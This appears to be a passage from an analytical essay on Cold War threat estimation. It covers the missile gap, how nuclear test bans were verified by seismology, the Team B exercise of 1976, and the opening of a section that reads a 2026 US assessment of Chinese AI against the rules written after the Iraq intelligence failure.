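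This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who made the decisions, but McNamara was also arguing against a large missile defence system, which gave him a reason to stress how each side's weapons provoke the other. He blamed uncertainty about the future, which is not quite the same as blaming the false gap. Congress mattered too. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that White House aides told Kennedy that about 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara wanted. In this account, McNamara agreed but said 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress. The military chiefs were asking for 3,000. If the story is accurate, four years of talk about Soviet superiority had set a political minimum for the missile force that remained after that superiority was disproved.

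### How Moscow responded

Part of the Soviet build-up was not a response to Kennedy's. An SS-7, the smaller missile that replaced the SS-6 as a weapon, exploded on its launch pad in October 1960 and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. The Soviets went ahead with flight tests of the SS-7 in February 1961 and of another new missile, the SS-8, in April. Both had been in development for years when Kennedy sent his requests to Congress. The 38 launchers the Soviets had in mid-1962 and the 91 they had in mid-1963 resulted mostly from decisions Moscow made before the Americans discovered how far ahead they were.

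In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He had plenty of these, and from there they could reach American cities. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from invasion and how much he wanted a cheap way to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs. He gave both reasons himself. Gilpatric's speech probably made the second more pressing by exposing the Soviet bluff.

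After the Cuban crisis, Moscow built ICBMs on a far larger scale and passed the American number of launchers around 1970. American analysts, who had long overestimated Soviet forces, now underestimated them for several years, which became one of the grievances behind the Team B exercise of 1976. McNamara described the Soviet build-up as partly a reaction to the American one. The order of events fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one in which Soviet leaders wanted parity with the United States from the beginning and reached it when their industry allowed. Penkovskiy's remark in 1961 that the missiles would come eventually supports the simpler account.

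Khrushchev also exaggerated Soviet strength, in his case to win concessions. His boasts helped Americans who wanted a larger force to get one. By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union was further behind the United States than when he began boasting.

### From counting missiles to limiting them

Corona satellites worked as well on later Soviet missiles as they had on the SS-6. ICBM silos were easy to spot because they were large, took a long time to dig, and had roads and fences around them. From the early 1960s the United States could count Soviet launchers almost as they were built, which made it possible to write an agreement about them. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers on each side. With no inspectors, each government relied on "national technical means", the agreements' term for monitoring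 systems that were chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's systems or hide its launchers from them.

The negotiators limited launchers because each side could count them in satellite photographs. The 1972 freeze did not limit warheads, and the photographs could not show how many a missile carried under its nose cone. Both countries later fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing even though each side could verify the launcher limit.

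## The nuclear test ban: warnings of Soviet cheating and what they did to an agreement

Satellites could count missile silos but could not measure an explosion deep underground, so governments relied on seismology, the study of the waves that earthquakes and explosions send through the earth. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, which the leaders of all three apparently wanted. American scientists and officials warned that Moscow could cheat by testing underground, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. In the 1980s American officials went further and accused the Soviet Union of breaking a later limit on the size of these tests. Of the Cold War cases, this one bears most directly on whether warnings about a rival can block an agreement to restrain a technology, because the governments were already negotiating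 one.

### The Geneva system

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to police a ban. Their only data from an underground nuclear test came from Rainier, an American explosion that released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the delegates accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first movement at some stations should be down.

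The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave inspectors with 20 unexplained events a year to investigate by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. In August, both sides endorsed a system based on his plan. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October, and the three powers suspended testing.

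That same month, the United States had conducted a series of underground nuclear tests in Nevada called Hardtack II. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, based on the new data, the Geneva system's threshold was about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes would look just like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the figure for those two countries was about zero.

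Romney was badly wrong, but opponents of the ban had not invented the new data. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told senior officials in December 1958 that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. The memorandum also records a tactical view that a breakdown of the talks over controls would look far better in public than one over the link between a test ban and wider disarmament.

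Only two of the eight Hardtack II explosions gave useful seismic data, and fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded them had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. From this data Romney estimated how many earthquakes occur, how small an event the network could detect, and how large a signal a given bomb produces. Richards and Zavales show that all three estimates were too pessimistic, which recalls Kaufmann's warning sign of worst-case assertions on loosely related questions. The first-motion test, however, turned out to be even less reliable than the Americans believed, because background noise often hides which way the ground moves first. With the methods available in 1959, the Geneva system might well have disappointed its supporters.

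### The big hole

While the two sides were arguing about Hardtack, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation raised a more discouraging possibility. He calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity could shrink its seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300.

When a bomb explodes in a tightly packed hole, the pressure pushes the surrounding rock past its elastic limit, the point beyond which it no longer springs back. The rock flows outwards and leaves a new cavity, and the strength of the slower seismic waves depends on the size of this cavity. In a big enough hole, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the pressure there is too low to deform the rock permanently, and only weak waves travel outwards. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, Berkner passed on the finding that once the hole is large enough to keep the rock elastic, making it larger brings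 no extra benefit.

The volume of the cavity needed to muffle a nuclear explosion grows in proportion to the yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, gives a minimum radius in salt of about 25 metres for one kiloton. A five-kiloton explosion would therefore need a radius of 25 × ∛5, or about 43 metres, which makes a cavity about 86 metres wide. A 20-kiloton explosion would need a radius of about 68 metres.

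Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory to the Soviet delegation in late 1959. Bethe later said the Russians "seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it, but after several meetings they accepted that the theory was valid.

Estimates of how much a cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion differed widely. In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought it would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. In 1960 RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* kept the factor of 300, citing a series of chemical explosions in salt called Cowboy, and concluded that a country could hide a 20-kiloton test in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed. Nuclear experiments in 1966 and 1985 both gave a factor of about 70 at low frequencies. The Cowboy results were misleading partly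 because chemical explosives work less efficiently in a large cavity, which made the muffling look stronger than it was. RAND had also compared a muffled shot in salt with an ordinary shot in Nevada's softer rock, and American scientists believed at the time that salt carried a weaker signal. But in December 1961 a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexican salt produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one in Nevada.

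So Latter had found a real weakness but overstated it by a factor of about four. He and his colleagues also said little about how hard it would be to dig the cavity. The Americans planned one of their own for a shot of only 100 tons, and they did not have to keep it secret, as a cheater would. They expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

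### Twenty inspections or three

If instruments could not identify every event, inspectors would have to visit the sites of some. The talks gradually narrowed to how many visits a year the Soviet Union would allow.

| Date | United States wanted | Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | about 20 | no fixed quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12–20 | none |
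| Winter of 1962–63 | 8–10 | 2–3 |

In 1962 better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the United States soon reduced the number of inspections it demanded. This is fairly good evidence that the alarming estimates of 1959 had pushed the demand up, and that the demand was not just an excuse. The Soviet Union hardly changed its offer. It regarded inspectors as spies and said their number was a political question, so better seismology gave it no reason to offer more. It did propose sealed automatic recorders on its territory, but it would accept only three, and the Americans wanted at least seven.

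In August 1961 the Soviet Union ended the testing pause with its largest series of explosions up to then, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. An American panel led by Bethe later concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the pause. This gave Americans a good reason to distrust a moratorium without controls, but it was not evidence of secret underground testing, because the Soviets announced that they were resuming.

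Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In January 1963 the physicist Edward Teller told influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In March Romney testified that muffling a test could weaken its signal by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two governments had agreed on a number.

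In Moscow in July, the American envoy Averell Harriman tried once more for a complete ban, then settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea. The treaty required no inspections, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. To win the military chiefs' support, Kennedy promised to continue a vigorous programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

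### Measuring Kazakhstan by Nevada's rocks

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75, but the Defense Secretary insisted on 150, probably because that would disrupt the American weapons programme least. Explosions that large were easy to detect, so the argument was now about measuring their size. From 1976 the Air Force reported that several Soviet tests were well over the limit.

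Analysts first measure an explosion's seismic magnitude, *m*, and then convert it into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

*m = A + B log Y + bias correction*

*A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield, and the logarithm is to base 10. The bias correction accounts for differences between test sites. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits seismic energy well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there than in Nevada.

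The constants that the US government used were secret, but Richards and Zavales give published formulas for both places:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Suppose the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed. Since log 150 is 2.176, the magnitude would be 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176), or 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would get log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, which is a yield of about 465 kilotons, 3.1 times the true yield.

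The Americans had seen this overestimation on their own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Even so, when the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted the need for a correction in 1977, they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. In the worked example, the full correction for a 150-kiloton test is 0.4 of a magnitude unit. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would still estimate the yield of that legal test at about 265 kilotons.

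The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* suggests that the correction was political, a way for President Carter to avoid confronting Moscow, and adds that within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at what seemed to be about twice the limit. The Alaskan explosion is strong evidence against the first claim, because it took place more than a decade before Carter's decision. As for the second, a legal test would look almost that large if analysts applied only half the correction. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan did get larger about two years after the treaty was signed, but Moscow may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

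From 1981 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows how officials treated uncertainty as grounds for suspicion. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that, because the usual margin of error was a factor of two, a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency said that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and continued, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". He was holding reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, which is another of Kaufmann's signs.

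The Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Depending on the correction used, about ten of more than 200 tests seemed to exceed it, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article is not independent of it. Better support comes from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which had every reason to want testing to continue but whose own statistical studies also found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

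### The joint experiments of 1988

The 1974 treaty had a remedy for the dispute. Once both countries ratified it, they would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. But the Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and so the data that would have helped stayed in Moscow. (Many experts questioned how much the data would be worth, since the treaty gave the United States no way to check them.)

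President Reagan wanted to measure explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists watched and measured a test at each other's sites, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

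The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. The chief American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below 150 and that neither side had a problem with it. That was reasonable, because any method will sometimes give a reading over the limit for a test just under it, but American officials had been slower to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

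On the day of the second test, Reagan said that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). For the older dispute, the Semipalatinsk test mattered more as a calibration. Because its yield was measured on site, seismologists could work out how strong a signal a given yield produces in that rock and correct their estimates of earlier tests there. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five past explosions. The US government refused to publish any of these figures, although Moscow had agreed to their release, so outsiders turned to a Soviet journal that listed the yields of many tests. For four of these tests, readings from a Norwegian station agreed with the listed yields to within 30 percent.

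In February 1990 the annual American report on Soviet compliance stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested some. In September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new procedures for checking compliance. The argument over Soviet cheating had lasted more than a decade, but it faded within two years after the two sides measured the same explosions. The Cold War was ending, which must have helped.

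Joint measurement works only when a country announces its test in advance, so it can't rule out a hidden one. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a muffled test on 22 June 2020. An American official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the 1996 comprehensive treaty, said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can identify a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test, but a small, well-muffled one might leave none. In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled test looks like, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation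 By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

### Did the warnings cost a wider ban?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials misrepresented the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Some of their strongest evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued CORRTEX because it could not detect secret tests. Those officials reasoned that the longer negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to put off a complete ban. The administration also turned down a proposal in 1987 to put 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

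This is strong evidence of politicisation, but weaker evidence that the accusations prevented a ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban for other reasons, and it declined to join a Soviet testing moratorium that lasted from 1985 to 1987. Van der Vink and Paine themselves call the administration's unwillingness the main obstacle. Without the charge of cheating, officials would have had to defend testing on its merits. That might have been harder, but they would probably still have continued testing.

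The opposite reading, that the warnings exposed real weaknesses and led to better verification, fits the earlier period quite well. The Berkner panel called for raising spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, and the government spent that much. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations. In the early 1960s researchers found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions of similar magnitude, which distinguished the two far better than first motion did. According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, without the Geneva network.

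Those improvements came too late for the treaty. In 1963 both leaders wanted a complete ban. But exaggerated estimates of unidentifiable earthquakes and muffled tests had raised the number of inspections Washington thought it needed, and had given the ban's opponents in Congress their best arguments. The warnings therefore probably did more damage then than in the 1980s, even though the people who gave the earlier ones were more honest. Soviet secrecy was also an obstacle, because it kept Moscow's offer at two or three inspections. The risk of undetected tests was real too. Even in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that no existing method could confidently identify muffled tests below one or two kilotons. A complete ban would have meant accepting that some very small tests might go unnoticed, and even with a few more years of data, the Senate might not have given such a ban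 the 67 votes it needed.

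## Team B, 1976: mirror imaging and the fear of underestimating

After the missile gap proved false in 1961, American intelligence agencies began to err the other way, and for most of the 1960s they forecast fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1959 that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack, published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet threat, although the public remembered them for exaggerating it. Two years later the government let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, reinterpret its secret intelligence, and the panel concluded that the official estimates were still far too reassuring.

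### The forecasts of the 1960s

Wohlstetter had a strong case on ICBMs. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates and later on arms negotiations, sets out the declassified forecasts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Launchers deployed by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
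| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Each time, the Soviet Union ended up with more launchers than the top of the forecast range. Even the Air Force, whose forecasts were usually the most pessimistic, predicted only 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970.

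The forecasts for the next year or two were accurate because satellites could detect silos under construction. For later years, the estimators had to guess Moscow's aims. They assumed it wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. In 1964 they stated, with no agency dissenting, that Moscow would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The estimates would have been much more accurate if analysts had simply assumed that Soviet leaders would do what American leaders had done.

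An article in The New York Review of Books objected that the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse" of what Wohlstetter claimed, and that the threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. For ICBMs in the 1960s that is wrong, as the table shows, but the result depends heavily on the weapon and period chosen. In the late 1960s the same agencies expected Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads to enter service years earlier than they did, in 1975. They also thought Moscow might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but it later accepted a limit of 100. During the missile gap itself, while they were forecasting hundreds too many ICBMs, they expected about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and Moscow built 709. Neither a general tendency to exaggerate out of fear nor a general tendency to reassure would produce this record.

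### An experiment in competition

In August 1975 the chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked President Ford to set a team of outside experts against the government's analysts. The board was a group of prominent outsiders that included Edward Teller, the physicist who had fought the test ban. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted and offered a review of the agency's past estimates instead. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes a board official who said the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had no choice but to accept the experiment. The CIA had also just raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The revision did not change the number of missiles counted by satellite, but it made people question the agency's other estimates.

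Bush agreed in June 1976 to three outside panels, on air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and a young arms control official named Paul Wolfowitz. Pipes proposed most of them, and the CIA approved them after rejecting two other names. They had twelve weeks and could read the same raw intelligence as the official estimators, though they had to read some of it at CIA headquarters.

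The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers deliberately chose members known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that this selection had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, and that a similar one in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

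Moynihan's answer is fair but incomplete. A one-sided panel can be useful, as a prosecutor is, if someone equally capable argues the other side, but nobody did so here. When the two teams met on 5 November 1976, the agencies sent junior analysts to debate generals, professors and former senior officials. Pipes recalls one analyst who could not say a word when asked a question and sat with his mouth open. The official team also had no opposing case to argue, since it included military analysts who already shared some of Team B's views.

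### What Team B concluded

By 1976 American nuclear policy rested largely on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other even after being hit first. Team B charged the estimators with assuming that Soviet leaders thought the same way. The panel called this mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the agencies' misunderstanding of Soviet aims. It argued that satellites and listening posts supplied excellent evidence about weapons but almost none about motives, so analysts assumed, often without noticing, that Soviet leaders wanted what an American would want.

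The panel concluded that Moscow sought superiority over the United States and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that Soviet power might become most threatening between about 1980 and 1983. It also judged that the civilian economy had not held back Soviet nuclear forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. As evidence, the panel cited Soviet military writings, the size of the missile programme, and more than 700 command posts and other facilities built to withstand nuclear attack.

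The panel's handling of contrary evidence is harder to defend. Soviet leaders had usually backed down in confrontations with the United States, but the panel attributed this to weakness and expected them to stop backing down as they grew stronger. It also attributed Khrushchev's apparent acceptance of mutual deterrence in the early 1960s to weakness. When Soviet officials said reassuring things privately to Westerners, the panel assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion. This assumption is partly reasonable, because misleading its own officers hurts a government in a way that misleading foreigners does not. But under these rules, almost nothing Moscow could say or do would have counted as evidence of moderate aims.

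Team B also suspected the estimators of playing down the Soviet build-up because alarming judgments would be awkward for arms talks and for détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered them to. The clearest documented case of interference, however, made an estimate more alarming. In 1969 an aide to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird persuaded the CIA's director to delete a judgment that Moscow would not find it feasible to build a force able to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The State Department's analysts restored the passage as a dissent.

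### Bombers, submarines and shelters

Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, and the US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could attack the United States or was meant for targets in Europe, China and at sea. CIA analysts had recently estimated that it could fly 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles and return without refuelling, while most of the other agencies put that distance at about 2,800. Team B thought the disagreement largely irrelevant, because the aircraft had refuelling probes and two refuellings would bring American targets within reach. Team B expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984".

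The Soviet Union had 235 Backfire bombers by then, according to Garthoff, and deployed them for operations around its own borders, as the CIA had predicted. Team B itself had listed most of the evidence for that view: few tankers, little refuelling practice, short training flights and no use of Arctic bases. It argued against this evidence partly by pointing out that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber and planned to refuel it on the way to Soviet targets, even though its unrefuelled range was shorter than Backfire's. This was mirror imaging, because the panel inferred what Soviet commanders might do with an aircraft from what American commanders did with theirs.

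Team B made a different mistake about submarines. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US nuclear force for the Soviet Union to destroy, because it could not find them. Since the mid-1960s, Soviet laboratories had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, such as by their magnetism or surface wake. American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B wrote that, given all that effort, the absence of one was "difficult to understand", and that the Soviets might "in fact" have deployed some already.

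The simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded. Failing to see a system can never make its existence more likely, however good the rival is at hiding things. Suppose an analyst begins by giving a 20 percent chance that such a system is in service, and believes that American intelligence would miss it half the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls to

*(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11*

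or 11 percent. If intelligence would miss the system nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 18 percent, and if the concealment is perfect it stays at 20. Heavy Soviet spending might be a reason to start from a higher figure than 20 percent, but the empty search still cannot raise it. The Air Force officers who had explained missing ICBMs by imagining them in barns made the same error.

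Team B also made a sounder argument. The official estimate gave the Soviets little chance of success within ten years, and the panel objected that nobody understood the research well enough to be so confident. It was reasonable to ask for a wider margin of error, though Garthoff reports that the threat did not arise.

The panel was partly right about civil defence. It said that the Soviet programme of shelters and evacuation plans was larger than the estimates had allowed, and the CIA, which had already begun to re-examine the subject, agreed that year. But Team B also said there was "no reason to believe" Moscow would fail to hold casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level. It put the Soviet aim at fewer than 10 million. The CIA later calculated that an American attack would kill about 85 million people immediately, not counting later deaths, if the Soviet Union had made little or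 no preparation, 60 million if everyone in the cities reached a shelter, and 15 million if the cities had been completely evacuated as well.

### What later reviews found

In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found, by Garthoff's summary, that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Moscow would modernise those forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons, the agencies forecast ten too early and only one too late. From 1978 to 1985 even the lowest warhead estimates were higher than the number the Soviet Union deployed. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) mentions projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. In 1990, close to the peak, all Soviet long-range missiles and bombers together carried about 10,700.

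The most consequential mistake was about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. To destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos, a Soviet warhead had to land very close to them. By 1978 the agencies believed that the newest Soviet missiles were accurate enough to put the Minuteman force at risk by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". A reassessment in the mid-1980s moved the date to the early 1990s. Podvig, in a summary on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, concludes that the window never existed. Even if it had, American submarines and bombers could still have retaliated, as the agencies repeatedly noted in their official estimates.

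Soviet defence spending followed a similar course. From 1976 American analysts put its growth at 4 to 5 percent a year, and officials under both Carter and Reagan cited the figures when they asked for more money. In 1982 CIA analysts calculated that growth had averaged only about 2 percent since 1976, and that purchases of weapons had hardly grown. Over six years, annual growth of 4.5 percent adds about 30 percent to a budget, while 2 percent adds about 13 percent. The CIA disclosed the new figures to a congressional committee in 1983. According to Garthoff, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger simply stopped mentioning the subject. The slowdown began at about the time Team B was describing a build-up that nothing at home would restrain, though it doesn't prove that civilian needs had constrained the military.

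Team B was probably not the main cause of these errors. Estimates of missile accuracy rose because Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than American analysts had expected. Garthoff thinks the panel had little direct effect on the estimates, though it encouraged the military agencies in their dissents and made some of the CIA's language on Soviet aims more equivocal. Pipes recalls a larger effect, writing that by December 1976 the official team had come round to his position "in all essential points". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which interviewed people on both sides, rejected a press claim that the panel had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees.

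The panel had a greater effect on public debate. Its findings reached the *New York Times* within days of its last meeting, but the report stayed secret, so few readers could compare the conclusions with the evidence. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official view more pessimistic. Moynihan, who admired the panel, observed in early 1978 that its main idea had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. Team B's influence on that change is hard to judge because many officials already had the same worries.

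### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders mainly argue that it was right about Soviet doctrine, and they do not rely on the bomber count. Soviet military journals did discuss how to win a nuclear war, and by the end of 1976 the official estimate also said that the Soviets were striving for "war-fighting and war-survival capabilities". An analyst who dismissed all of this as rhetoric would have misunderstood how Soviet officers planned.

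But officers may plan for things that political leaders don't think they can achieve. Military staffs are supposed to look for ways of winning, and the United States had nuclear war plans too. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, though he grants that the question cannot be fully settled. American analysts had also already studied Soviet doctrine. In 1961, they drew on secret journals that Oleg Penkovskiy had passed to the West to describe a lively argument among Soviet officers about how a nuclear war would go. They judged that Soviet leaders did not regard such a war as desirable.

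The other defence is that the exercise improved the process. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and says that some of the faults it identified persist. Pipes claims that analysts stopped mirror imaging in the following years. Independent sources support the criticism of method, though not necessarily the remedy. The Senate committee found the official discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful", and *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter on the Carter years, finds that most of the estimates dealt with weapons and military plans and made little effort to understand Moscow's political aims. According to the committee, the two technical panels, on air defence and missile accuracy, also had a productive exchange with the agencies. A draft CIA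 memorandum from February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, raises the possibility of treating the report as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged procedures and avoided the real question of who was right. Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. Team B does badly by that standard. It warned that within ten years Moscow might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave some support to its warning about growing Soviet boldness. But ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union and proposing radical disarmament.

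### Why the charge of mirror imaging settles so little

Mirror imaging did distort American estimates, but it made some too high and others too low. It raised the forecasts behind the missile gap because analysts credited Soviet industry with American capacity, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). It lowered the estimates of medium-range missiles because Americans regarded Europe and Asia as secondary theatres, whereas for Moscow they were where its enemies had bases. Garthoff's remark about the 1,000 American missiles implies that a bit more mirror imaging would have improved the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s.

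An accusation of mirror imaging means only that an analyst lacked evidence and assumed the rival thought like the analyst's own side. That assumption may still be true, and if it is false, the truth may be better or worse than the analyst assumed. When Team B lacked evidence, it was just as quick to assume that the rival was different.

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, appeared in the same year as the Team B report and explains why such disputes last so long. A state arming out of fear can look much like one arming for conquest, and observers tend to fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. Soviet silos and shelters were ambiguous in this way, so each team could see them as confirming its own view.

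Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, suggested a remedy in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts should compare the competing explanations and look for evidence that fits one much better than the others. The Backfire bomber's refuelling probes were weak evidence of its purpose, because a bomber meant for Europe might have them too. A better test was whether Moscow had a large tanker fleet and crews who practised long flights. It would have needed both if it intended hundreds of Backfires to attack the United States, and American intelligence could watch for them. Likewise, anyone who accuses American officials of mirror imaging China's AI aims still needs evidence of what China is doing.

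## The 2026 US threat assessment on AI, read against the rules written after Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong about all three, and the government later wrote rules for how analysts should support their judgments and express doubt. Those rules also apply to what the agencies now write about Chinese AI.

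### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were parts for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department disagreed, because the tubes were a poor fit for a centrifuge but matched the casing of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

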